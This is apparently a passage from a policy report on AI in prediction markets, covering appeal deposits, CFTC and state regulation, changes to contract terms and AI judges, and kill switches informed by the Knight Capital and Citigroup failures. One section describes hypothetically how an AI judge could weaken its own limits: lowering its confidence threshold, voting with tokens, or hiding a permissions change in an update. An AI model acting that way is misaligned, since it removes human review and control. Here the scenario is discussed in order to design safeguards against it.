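A $750 appeal bond would leave many wrong rulings in small markets uncorrected. A deposit of 5% of the disputed amount would be fairer, because small traders would no longer need a stronger case than large ones. Someone with a $300 claim would put up $15, and someone with a $100,000 claim would put up $5,000. An appeal would be worthwhile for either of them if its chance of success were above about 5%.

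Small deposits don't cover a $600 review. Traders could pool them, but if each deposit is 5% of the trader's claim, they would need $12,000 in claims to cover it. The operator could pay the difference from its fees. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should refund the deposits and pay for the whole review, since the AI it chose made the mistake. Very small markets would have to use a cheaper review by one person.

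In a large market, the operator could require a review without waiting for an appeal, since a $600 review would cost only 0.012% of a $5 million payout.

#### How long the money stays locked

The operator has to hold the payout until the appeal period ends. At an interest rate of 4% a year, holding $5 million for three more days costs the winners about $1,640, or about 3 cents for every $100. If the review reduces the chance of a wrong payout by one percentage point, it saves the rightful winners $50,000 on average.

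Some traders lose more than interest while they wait, because they need the money or want to place another bet. They can often sell instead. People kept trading the Venezuelan contracts during the dispute, for example. But a seller has to accept a discount for the risk that the judges will rule the other way, and the discount can be far larger than the lost interest.

A loser can also appeal just to delay the payout. Requiring a deposit makes this expensive, and a fixed deadline for the review limits the delay. The contract should state what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline, so that a blocked vote or an absent panel can't delay the payout indefinitely.

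### Whether losing traders would accept an AI's ruling

Agreement among human judges doesn't always satisfy the losers. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia, bet $567 against a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, he told the Wall Street Journal in the investigation that Mint republished. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the voting tokens went to the view that the truce covered Hezbollah. Wilhelm thought the voters had misread the rules. He and other losing traders set up a forum called "Whale Eaters" to discuss suspected manipulation by large token holders.

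An AI judge would address the suspicion that the judges had bet on the outcome, but not Wilhelm's objection to how they read the rules. He might have found it even harder to accept a reading with no person to defend it. His case shows what losing traders complain about, but not how common such complaints are or whether an AI judge would make them rarer.

An operator could find out by assigning small disputes at random to an AI or a human panel. Both groups would get written reasons and the same right of appeal. The operator could then compare how often the losers appeal and how many are still trading a month later. With 500 disputes in each group, a difference between appeal rates of 20% and 27% would be unlikely to be due to chance. The operator should also ask the losers whether they thought the procedure was fair, because some will appeal a ruling they consider fair if enough money is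 at stake.

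## Who writes and changes the rules

A right of appeal gives traders little protection if the operator can withdraw it during a dispute. Traders accept a contract's wording when they buy, but their payout also depends on rules that others can change, including the law on what an exchange may list, the program that holds the money and the instructions an AI judge follows.

### Six groups with power over a market

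| Who | What they can change | How fast | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which contracts are legal and who regulates them | Usually months or years | Voters, the president (by veto), courts |
| Regulator | How the law applies, and which contracts may stay listed | From a day to many months | The public in comments, exchanges and states in court |
| Operator | Terms, fees, clarifications and choice of judge | Minutes, unless someone requires notice | Traders and the regulator |
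| Token holders | Rulings on disputed outcomes | Days | Other token holders, or an operator with an override |
| Holders of upgrade keys | The program that holds the money and pays winners | Minutes, unless the program imposes a delay | Other key holders |
| Supplier of the AI model | How the model behaves and whether it is available | At once, or after a notice period | The operator, as a customer |

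An upgrade key is a secret code that lets its holder replace a program on a blockchain. Developers can make such a program permanent, but they often build it in two parts, with one part at a fixed address that passes every request to the other. Whoever holds the key can replace the second part, so the program that controls a trader's money may change the day after she checks it.

A group higher in the table can sometimes overrule one below it. In 2010, for example, the CFTC approved contracts on film box-office receipts, and Congress then excluded those receipts from the legal definition of a commodity. But laws and regulations don't help a trader much if someone with an upgrade key has already moved the money.

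### How a US exchange lists a contract

An exchange licensed by the CFTC can list a new contract without the agency's permission. It can certify that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, and start trading immediately, according to a January 2026 court brief reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026). This process, called self-certification, leaves the CFTC to find and stop a bad contract.

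In March 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that they must monitor trading in real time and list only contracts that aren't easy to manipulate, as The National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* explains.

Self-certification suits an exchange that uses AI to draft contracts because nobody outside has to approve each one, but this makes the exchange's own check more important. An employee who certifies 20 contracts in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, enough to open the settlement source and look for a missing case. If an AI drafts 2,000 contracts a day, she has about 14 seconds for each. The exchange could instead have her approve a template, such as "Will the high temperature in [city] exceed [number] on [date]?", and let the AI fill in only the blanks.

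### The CFTC's public-interest rule

US law also lets the CFTC ban a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if the agency finds it contrary to the public interest. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will make that decision, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so in February 2027 at the earliest.

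The CFTC reads the law as requiring three steps before it can ban a contract. It must find, in order, that the contract depends on an event, that it involves one of the listed activities, and that it is against the public interest. BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror?* stresses that even contracts on war face case-by-case review rather than a blanket ban.

The definition of "gaming" determines how many contracts the CFTC can review. Every event contract resembles a bet, so a definition based on gambling could cover nearly all of them. The CFTC called that approach "overbroad" and limited the term to the game itself. It can therefore review a contract on a football match, but it says the law doesn't allow the same scrutiny of contracts on elections. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the agency would probably block contracts on athletes'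 injuries, sporting events involving minors, and violence among participants. Consumer advocates object to the treatment of elections because they think betting on them endangers the integrity of the vote.

#### What the test means for AI

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency's June draft, proposes three factors for judging any contract on a listed activity: whether its price provides useful information, whether it threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can administer it. The last two could matter for AI. An exchange would have a weak case on both if it settled a war contract from a map that anyone can edit, or with an AI judge it had never tested.

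That interpretation relies on general terms, however. The draft's long table of contents has headings on war, sport and games of chance but none on AI, and The Block and Hindustan Times mention no AI provision in the final rule. An exchange that lets a model write or resolve its contracts remains responsible for certifying and administering them.

#### A slow review of fast contracts

The June draft gave the CFTC 90 days to review a contract. The CFTC would have to issue written findings, and the review would end automatically if the agency issued no order against the contract, according to Holland & Knight (2026). KPMG warned in *Prediction Markets* (2026) that an exchange could list a contract before the CFTC decided that it was against the public interest.

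A ban after 90 days would come about 12 weeks too late for a contract on next Sunday's match. It could still stop the exchange from listing the next such contract, but AI makes it easier to produce contracts faster than anyone can review them. An exchange that listed 1,000 a day would list 90,000 during one 90-day review. The draft partly addressed this by letting the CFTC consolidate reviews, so that one decision could cover many similar contracts.

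#### How durable the rule is

The CFTC took just under six months to turn its draft into a final rule, after receiving more than 1,000 comments. It can move much faster, as it did with an October rule that took effect the day it was published (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*).

The CFTC can also reverse itself. In 2026 it withdrew a proposal on event contracts that it had made two years earlier. At the time of the December rule, Michael Selig was the only member of the five-seat commission, so he could set federal policy for the whole US market alone. The Senate was close to confirming two more members, one of them a Democrat, and a fuller commission might change that policy again.

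Congress can intervene too. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator on the committee that oversees the CFTC, said he would push lawmakers to strike down the December rule. President Trump could veto that, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. An exchange can also challenge a CFTC decision in court, as Kalshi did successfully after the agency rejected its contracts on control of Congress in 2023.

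### Federal regulators against the states

A larger dispute is whether the CFTC is the right regulator. Congress gave the agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses. The legal definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC argues that contracts on sport qualify because sport generates billions of dollars in economic activity, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply to them.

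States reply that the exchanges run illegal gambling businesses that avoid gambling taxes and let minors take part. Some states have banned sports contracts. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, points out that Kalshi has adopted safeguards like those on gambling platforms, including a list of people who have asked to be kept from gambling. The group argues that a genuine derivatives exchange wouldn't need such a list. The argument has some force, but a company may adopt a sensible protection without conceding that it is a gambling business.

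If a $10 contract on a football match is a swap, as the CFTC holds, a $10 bet with a bookmaker on the same match would seem to be one too, and the public can trade swaps only on a licensed exchange. The CFTC's October rule avoided this problem by excluding licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition of a swap. The agency also proposed adding event contracts to the definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Attorneys general from 43 states and the District of Columbia asked it to withdraw that proposal and widen the exclusion for gambling (Tupikova, 2026, *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule*).

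BTC-ECHO reports that appeals courts have mostly ruled against the CFTC's position. The Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the western United States, held that Nevada could regulate sports betting on these exchanges. California sued on 2 December. ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) reports that states, the National Football League and others have urged the Supreme Court to take up the question.

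Kalshi's general counsel, Yaakov Roth, called the December rule a "game-changer" because it rescinds older regulations that some judges had relied on to define gaming. The rule does remove that argument, but an act of Congress defines "swap", and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Former senator Chris Dodd, whose name is on the 2010 act that gave the CFTC authority over swaps, has also objected to the agency's definition of gaming (O'Boyle, 2026), though his opinion doesn't bind the courts either.

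The result will also affect who can regulate AI in these markets. If the CFTC wins, one agency could set a national standard for AI judges, or decline to set any. If the states win, an exchange might need different contract terms and procedures in Nevada and California for the same football match. State rules could offer more protection, but splitting traders between separate markets would mean less liquidity in each.

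#### Cancelling bets in Britain

Britain treats betting exchanges, where customers bet against one another, as gambling. The Gambling Commission licenses them, and under the Gambling Act 2005 it can cancel a bet that it considers substantially unfair, normally within six months of the result. The exchange must then return the money.

The CFTC's public-interest rule covers what an exchange may list, whereas the British power applies to bets that have already been settled and could help someone who lost because an opponent planted false evidence. The Act predates proposals for AI judges and has no special provision for them. A trader would have to show that the bet was unfair, and an AI judge's error alone might not be enough.

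### Changing the terms after trading starts

The market's operator, rather than a legislature or regulator, writes most of the wording that decides who gets paid, and may add to it while people are trading.

Suppose a contract pays if a prime minister leaves office by 30 June. In May he falls into a coma and his deputy takes over. The terms don't cover this, so traders guess and YES trades at $0.50. If the operator announces that a temporary replacement counts as leaving office, YES rises to about $1. If it announces the opposite, YES may fall to $0.10. Either way, the operator has chosen who gets the money, even if it believes it was only explaining the terms.

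The announcement is also valuable inside information before it is published. An employee who knew that the replacement would count could buy 10,000 YES contracts for $5,000 and double her money. Operators should ban the people who write clarifications from trading and publish each clarification to everyone at the same time.

Clarifying early does much less damage. In January, when the prime minister was healthy, traders might have put the chance of a temporary replacement at 2%. Settling the question then could have moved the price by at most about 2 cents. An AI model could help by listing dozens of odd cases before a contract opens and looking for more each week, while a person decides which ones need an answer.

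An operator can also go beyond explaining the terms and change them. If the terms clearly state that only a formal resignation counts, an operator that pays YES because the prime minister will obviously never return has changed the contract. The outcome may seem fairer, but traders who bought NO because they read the terms carefully lose money. Traders similarly disagreed about whether the clarification Polymarket issued during a vote on the Trump and Xi contract explained the rules or changed them.

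#### Why refunds are difficult

An operator that cancels a flawed contract may not have enough money to give everyone a refund. Suppose Ann buys YES at $0.40 and Ben buys NO at $0.60, so the operator holds $1. Ann then sells her contract to Carla for $0.90. Refunding Ben and Carla what they paid would cost $1.50. The extra 50 cents is Ann's profit, which she may already have withdrawn.

The operator can always afford to settle at a single price. At $0.70, for example, Carla would receive 70 cents and Ben 30 cents, and both would lose money. Choosing the price matters as much as choosing a winner, so the contract should specify in advance how to set it. It could use the average price over the day before the disputed event, which is harder to manipulate than the price of the last trade.

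### When a new model is a new rule

An operator that uses an AI judge can change what a contract means by changing the judge's prompt, without editing the contract itself. For example, two contracts may both pay if "credible reports confirm" an event. If one judge is instructed to answer NO when it finds no such reports, and the other to ask a person, the contracts could pay differently when the evidence is missing.

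In Wen and colleagues' test on 259 disputed markets, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official outcome in about 29 more markets than GPT-4o did. An operator that replaced one model with the other would therefore have changed who won at least that many disputes, or 11% of the total. The number could be much higher, since the models may also have disagreed in cases where GPT-4o matched the official outcome.

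Traders may react to a change of AI judge before the new model makes any ruling. Suppose they think the current model has an 80% chance of deciding YES, and its replacement only 60%. The contract's price falls from $0.80 to $0.60 as soon as they hear of the change. Someone with 1,000 YES contracts loses $200, although nothing has happened in the outside world.

Prompt edits can also have large effects, as Barton and colleagues found when they moved a single sentence about fees. An engineer might make such an edit to tidy the text without thinking of it as a rule change.

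A single number in the settings can matter as much as the prompt. In Kota's test, if the models had also settled the questions on which they agreed with lower confidence, the number of wrong rulings issued without a human check would have risen from 12 to 114, with no change to the wording of the contracts.

#### Changes by the supplier

The model's supplier can cause similar changes without meaning to affect the market. It may update the model without changing the product name, or tighten a safety filter so that the model stops answering questions about assassinations. This would be a minor inconvenience for most customers, but an operator with open contracts on a war could lose the model that decides how they settle.

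The operator can reduce this risk by specifying an exact model version and negotiating a notice period longer than its longest contract. It could also run an open model itself, but its own engineers could then alter the copy in use.

#### Testing a replacement

Before changing a judge, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same past cases with the same evidence. It should count every case where their answers differ, including those where the new version is more accurate, because any difference could change who gets paid.

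Suppose the answers match in all 500 test cases. A standard statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of differences at about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, up to 60 of 10,000 open contracts could have different outcomes. The past cases may also be easier than the new ones. Testing is a good way to choose a judge for future contracts, but it can't prove that a change is harmless for existing ones.

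### Making the rules harder to change

#### Fixing the terms when a contract opens

The safest policy is to apply rule changes only to contracts that open afterwards. Hall proposed locking an AI judge's model, prompt and sources. This policy would also lock the search service, the number of runs, the method of combining answers and the threshold for calling in a person.

The operator would have to run several versions of its judge at once, about 12 if it improves the judge every month and lists contracts lasting up to a year. Running them all costs money, and the older versions, with their known faults, would keep deciding cases unless the contracts let the operator send those cases to people.

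#### Public change logs

For each change, a public log should show the old and new text, the reason, who approved it and which open contracts it affects. Traders could then see whether the operator often makes changes shortly before large payouts. The log should cover model settings and prompts as well as contract terms.

A log doesn't prove that the operator runs the judge described in it, and if the supplier keeps the model private, outsiders can't rerun the judge to check. They can also spot a suspicious change only after the operator has made it, so a log works best with a delay before changes take effect.

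#### Delays

A program on a blockchain can enforce a waiting period, often called a timelock, between when an upgrade is announced and when it takes effect. With a 48-hour delay, a user who distrusts the new code has two days to withdraw her spare cash.

Delaying a rule change protects traders who already hold contracts much less than those who have yet to buy. If the operator announces that a new judge will start in two days, and everyone expects this judge to rule NO, the price of YES falls immediately. Someone holding YES has two days to sell, but only at the lower price, because buyers have read the same announcement. Even a month's notice wouldn't restore her loss, so the operator needs to exempt existing contracts from the change as well as announce it.

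Delays can also be dangerous when a program has a fault, because thieves can read about the repair and steal the money before the repair takes effect. Operators can let staff pause the program immediately but make them wait before changing it. A pause can still hurt people who need their money, but it doesn't let staff send that money elsewhere.

#### Several upgrade keys

An operator can require several people to approve each upgrade. Suppose five people each hold a key, and any three of them can approve an upgrade. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 if a single key controls upgrades.

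The calculation fails if one break-in can expose several keys, for example because all five people work for the operator and keep their keys on the company's computers. A better arrangement would give some keys to an outside auditor or a traders' representative. Requiring all five signatures would protect better against theft but might block an urgent repair. If each person has a 90% chance of being available, at least three will be available 99% of the time, but all five only 59%.

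#### Keeping an AI away from its own limits

Like a trading agent or a market maker, an AI judge shouldn't be able to loosen its own limits, for example by lowering the confidence it needs to rule without a person's involvement.

Removing one permission may not be enough, since the AI could still change the rules indirectly. Suppose an operator tells its AI judge to send no more than 5% of cases to people and lets it adjust its own settings to meet that target. In a month with many difficult cases, the judge can meet the target by lowering how confident it must be to decide a case alone. It would be following its instructions, but it would also be removing human review when that review was most useful. An AI that holds tokens might vote on the oracle's rulings, and one that writes software might include a change to its own permissions in a long update that a tired engineer approves.

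The operator should therefore list every setting, account and key that the AI can use, and keep the controls on a system that the AI can't reach through any of them. An AI could still suggest a change, which a person would make after the usual delay. Letting an AI tighten its own limits is less risky, but it can still cause harm. For example, if a market maker cuts its maximum position to zero, traders may have nobody to trade with.

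### Fixed rules or discretion

Fixed rules protect traders from an operator that changes its mind, but they also stop the operator from correcting its mistakes. Suppose an operator lists 10,000 contracts, and 50 of them have a drafting error that would pay the side that plainly should have lost. Under fixed rules, all 50 pay the wrong side. If staff can intervene, they might correct 40 of these but wrongly change 15 sound contracts, leaving 25 wrong payouts, half as many as under fixed rules. If they wrongly changed 60 sound contracts, there would be 70 wrong payouts, and traders would have been better off under fixed rules.

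Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without a public record of interventions. Drafting errors are also easier for traders to guard against than bad interventions. A careful buyer can read a contract's terms beforehand and offer less or stay away if they are odd, but she can't check a decision that the operator hasn't made yet.

Discretion is easier to defend if the person who uses it can't choose the winner. The operator could be allowed to stop a payout on grounds stated in the contract, such as forged evidence or a judge that no longer works, while reviewers who don't work for the operator decide what happens next. The operator could still abuse this power by stopping payouts that would hurt a favoured customer, but this would only delay the payout unless the reviewers agreed to change the result.

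The right balance between fixed terms and later intervention also depends on the contract. For the price of Bitcoin at 3 p.m., the terms can cover nearly everything in advance, and there is little reason to let anyone do more than name a backup data source. A contract on the end of a war may run for a year and depend on agreements that nobody has drafted yet. Its writers can't anticipate every form those agreements might take, so if the terms were completely fixed, the result would depend more on whether the wording happened to fit what occurred.

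## Human oversight and stopping the market

The authority to intervene is useful only if people can act before the money is lost. In 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded shares for about 45 minutes while staff who had the authority to switch it off looked for the cause. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

### Before, during or after

A person can approve an AI's action before it happens, watch the AI work and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

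Approval works only if the decision can wait while a person checks it. The wording of a new contract can usually wait a day, but a quote on a live football match is out of date within seconds. An approved order can also become out of date. If a principal approves buying 100 YES contracts at the market price and news breaks before the order reaches the exchange, she may pay $0.90 each instead of $0.62. Her approval should therefore include a maximum price and an expiry time.

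Human monitoring suits an AI that acts every few minutes, or whose actions take effect after a delay. For example, a person could follow one of the agents in Prediction Arena, and Polymarket's two-hour objection period gives people time to catch a wrong proposal.

People can review AI agents' quotes afterwards however fast the agents post them, because a reviewer can spend a week on a sample drawn from a million quotes. This review can't prevent the first loss, so it is enough on its own only if each mistake is small or reversible.

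| Task | Oversight that suits its speed |
|---|---|
| Writing the terms | Approval of each contract or template |
| Supplying liquidity | Approval of the loss budget, automatic limits on quotes, later review of samples |
| Trading | Approval of unusually large orders, monitoring of slow agents, automatic limits on fast ones |
| Deciding the outcome | Monitoring during the objection period, approval of large or disputed payouts |
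| Watching for abuse | Approval before freezing an account, later review of a sample of ignored flags |

### Two failures in conventional markets

#### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, traces the failure to a server that was left out of a software update. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. The eighth still held "Power Peg", a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old function.

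Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which lose money if prices rise.

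Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limit, sound an alarm or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

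Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to diagnose it while it was still trading.

#### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created instructions to sell $444 billion of shares. A price feed was down, so the field the trader checked multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

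A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these cancelled $248 billion of the orders. The others were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final window correctly showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Later controls blocked or suspended most of the remaining orders, and an algorithm was due to spread the sales over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost $48 million.

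Two teams should have caught the error sooner. The first was covering for the usual monitoring desk because of staff leave. It received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. While the market was falling, its staff phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. The second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

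A hard limit on the total value of the basket would have blocked the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk didn't have one. Citigroup had also loosened another control in March 2020 because of the pandemic, raising the price move that would suspend orders in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed that change until after the incident. An operator that temporarily loosens a limit on an AI should give the change an expiry date.

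### Why people are too slow

The loss from a fault that a person has to stop is

rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

Citigroup's orders began trading at 08:56:40. The trader noticed a problem at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The $48 million loss averaged about $3.5 million a minute. At that rate, the three and a half minutes after the trader noticed cost about $12 million. A more attentive trader would have reduced the loss but couldn't have prevented it.

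The same formula explains why a person can supervise one AI and not another. Suppose a trading agent places a $50 order every five minutes and loses 5% on each, an average of $0.50 a minute. A principal who checks it hourly will find that it has lost about $30. Now suppose an AI market maker sells YES contracts for 10 cents less than they are worth, and traders buy 2,000 a minute. It loses $200 a minute, so if its supervisor takes six minutes to notice, three to decide and one to stop it, the loss is $2,000.

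Multiplying the average rate of loss by the average time can understate the expected loss, because the fastest faults may also take the longest to understand. Suppose half of all faults cost $1 million a minute for two minutes, and the other half cost $10 million a minute for 20 minutes. Multiplying the averages, $5.5 million a minute and 11 minutes, gives $60.5 million, but the true average loss is $101 million. Knight's monitoring tool had this weakness, since it was least reliable when trading was heaviest.

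With an automatic limit, the maximum loss is roughly

the limit + rate of loss × the software's reaction time.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the size of a position, but it made the mistake of relying on people to enforce the limit. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Software could have acted much faster than people did. At Knight's average rate of loss, software that took a tenth of a second to enforce a loss limit would have let losses exceed that limit by about $17,000.

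An AI judge's mistakes cost nothing until the operator pays out. If the operator holds a $5 million payout for two hours, a person who spots the mistake after 90 minutes prevents the entire loss, but after three hours it may be too late to prevent any of it. Lengthening the delay can therefore help as much as adding reviewers.

### How automatic controls work

| | Pre-trade control | Kill switch | Trading halt |
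|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One order breaks a limit | Losses or activity pass a limit, or a person presses a button | Conditions set by the exchange |
| Who or what acts | Software at the broker or exchange | Software, the principal, the broker or the exchange | The exchange's software or staff |
| Open orders | Stay in place | The switch cancels them | The exchange keeps or cancels them |
| Positions | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless someone sells them | Unchanged, and holders can't sell on that exchange |
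| Restart | The next valid order goes through | Someone resets the switch | The exchange reopens the market |

A pre-trade control acts on one order at a time, so after a rejection the agent can immediately try again with a smaller order. A kill switch cancels an agent's open orders and stops it from placing more.

Kalshi's *Order groups* describes a kill switch for traders on the exchange. A trader chooses a limit between 1 and 1,000,000 contracts and attaches orders to a group. If trades in the group exceed the limit within any 15 seconds, Kalshi cancels the group's waiting orders and accepts no new ones until someone resets the group. With a limit of 300 contracts, the market maker in the example above would stop after about nine seconds and lose around $30 instead of $2,000. A single large trade could take the market maker further past the limit.

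A slower loss would not trigger the switch. An AI could sell 300 underpriced contracts every 15 seconds without exceeding the limit, and in an hour it would sell 72,000 and lose $7,200. The trader therefore also needs a stop on cumulative losses.

Kalshi also lets a trader trigger the cancellation by hand. The same set of commands can reset the group or change its limit, so an AI with full access could restart its own trading. The principal should not give the AI access to those two commands.

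Another type of kill switch acts when the trader's system stops sending messages. At the crypto exchange Kraken, a trader can start a timer that cancels all its orders unless its software keeps resetting the timer. This protects a market maker whose internet connection fails while its quotes are still live. It wouldn't have helped Knight, because its faulty server kept sending messages.

A kill switch normally cancels open orders but leaves existing positions alone, which is usually right for event contracts. A buyer who has paid in full can't lose more than that amount, whereas automatic selling could dump 1,000 contracts on a market with no serious buyers. But cancelling orders can leave a market maker exposed. If it has just bought 1,000 YES contracts and was about to buy NO to balance them, the switch leaves it with a bet on YES, and a person should decide what to do with that position.

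Before restarting an agent, staff should identify the fault, compare the agent's record of its positions with the exchange's, and test the repair with the agent disconnected from the market. Knight's failed repair shows the danger of experimenting on a live system. It makes sense to start with small limits and to have someone other than the engineer who made the repair approve the restart.

### Halting an event market

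A trading halt stops everyone from trading, including people who have done nothing wrong. *Risk controls for trading*, a CFTC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires licensed exchanges to have controls to prevent distorted prices and disruptions, including ways to pause or halt trading under conditions the exchange chooses.

In an event market, a halt might work as follows:

1. Software detects a trigger and stops matching orders.
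2. The exchange tells all traders at the same moment and lets them cancel orders but not trade.
3. Staff find out whether the cause is real news, a faulty program or manipulation.
4. The exchange collects new orders for a minute or two, then reopens at a single price that matches buyers with sellers.

The last step is an auction, so the fastest trader can't profit from a market maker's outdated offers. If the event becomes certain during the halt, competing buyers push the reopening price close to $1.

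#### Choosing a trigger

A sharp price movement alone is a poor reason to halt trading. Event contracts often jump to near $0 or $1 when the result is known, so an exchange that halted trading after every 30-cent move would stop it just as prices were becoming accurate. Better warning signs include one account making most of the trades, related contracts with contradictory prices, and a sudden increase in orders with no news to explain it. Each can have an innocent cause, so the first halt should be short.

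A halt can also help a manipulator who has just pushed up a price, because other traders can't correct it and the false price stays on the screen. The exchange should therefore mark the price as suspended or remove it.

#### When the event won't wait

The football match continues while trading is halted. Suppose YES on the leading team is at $0.62 when trading stops, and there is a 70% chance that it will reopen at $0.80 and a 30% chance that it will reopen at $0.20. The average is still $0.62, so the halt doesn't favour either side in advance. But a trader who wanted to sell 1,000 contracts can't do so during the halt, and if the price reopens at $0.20, she has $420 less than if she had sold before it. Anyone with an account on another exchange may be able to hedge there, which gives professional traders an advantage.

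An operator that decides when to halt trading can favour one side. In a market on whether a team will win, for example, a staff member who already knows that the other team has scored could stop trading before the YES holders sell. Automatic triggers, published in advance, make this harder. Staff will still need the power to halt trading when something unforeseen happens, but they should have to give a reason at the time and should not be allowed to hold positions.

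The event may also finish during the halt, leaving no market to reopen. A five-minute pause is less than 6% of a 90-minute match but half of its last ten minutes, so the exchange can set shorter halts near the end of an event. If the event ends during a halt, the exchange should settle the contract on the actual outcome, not the last price before the halt.

Scheduled news is easier to handle. An exchange could stop trading shortly before an interest-rate announcement and reopen afterwards with an auction. Market makers wouldn't have to race to cancel old quotes, but anyone who changed their mind during the halt couldn't trade on it before the announcement.

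### Approval by habit

Citigroup's trader had two chances to cancel the order and approved it both times. Reading 711 warnings at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour, so the design made it likely that the trader would skip them. The final window showed a single correct figure, $196 billion, but that didn't stop the trader either. The incident shows that asking someone to confirm an order doesn't ensure that they check it. One incident can't show how common this is, though, and the FCA doesn't establish that the trader routinely clicked through warnings.

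A person who approves an AI's trades or rulings could stop checking them carefully. If the first 500 are fine, she has little reason to study the next one. Her record won't show whether she has stopped reading, because she would also approve everything if the AI were excellent.

An operator can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches by adding deliberate ones to her queue, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. Suppose it plants 40 in a month and she catches 10. If the AI makes 20 real mistakes of similar difficulty, she will probably stop about 5 and approve the other 15. The operator could then send her fewer cases, or replace review of the most dangerous type with a hard limit.

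Approval may catch more errors if the person has to enter a key fact instead of clicking OK. At Citigroup, the confirmation window could have asked the trader to type the intended total. An entry of $58 million would not have matched $196 billion, and software could have rejected the order. A person who approves an AI judge's ruling could likewise enter the deciding date or quotation. This takes longer, so it is practical only for a few important decisions.

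### What existing rules require

#### United States

The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require licensed exchanges to have rules for traders that aim to prevent, detect and limit disruptions. Exchanges must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. An operator that offers event contracts to the US public must register as such an exchange, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* (2026). The principles therefore apply to Kalshi and Polymarket US, but not to Polymarket's international platform.

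The CFTC's 2021 principles leave much uncovered. The CFTC describes a disruption as an event that starts with a trader and significantly interferes with the exchange or other people's ability to trade. An agent could lose its principal's entire account without doing either. An AI judge's wrong ruling also falls outside the principles, which deal with orders and messages sent to the exchange. A 2015 CFTC proposal would have required controls at certain automated trading firms and brokers as well as exchanges, but the 2021 principles bind only exchanges.

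The SEC's market access rule requires brokers with access to a stock exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the failure. He believed he was certifying compliance, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had lost.

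The rule covers securities, so it doesn't apply to event contracts that the CFTC regulates as swaps. It would still be a useful model for brokers that handle an agent's trades on several prediction markets.

In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how its requirements on surveillance, risk management and system safeguards should apply to prediction markets. It also asked whether to allow trading on margin, where a trader puts up only part of the money at risk. Margin trading would weaken the case for leaving positions in place after a kill switch is used, because traders could lose more than they deposited.

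#### European Union

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically sets any part of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Software that only chooses where to send an order doesn't count. Firms that trade this way must meet requirements on testing, governance and pre-trade controls.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, which happened after Citigroup sold shares in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other markets.

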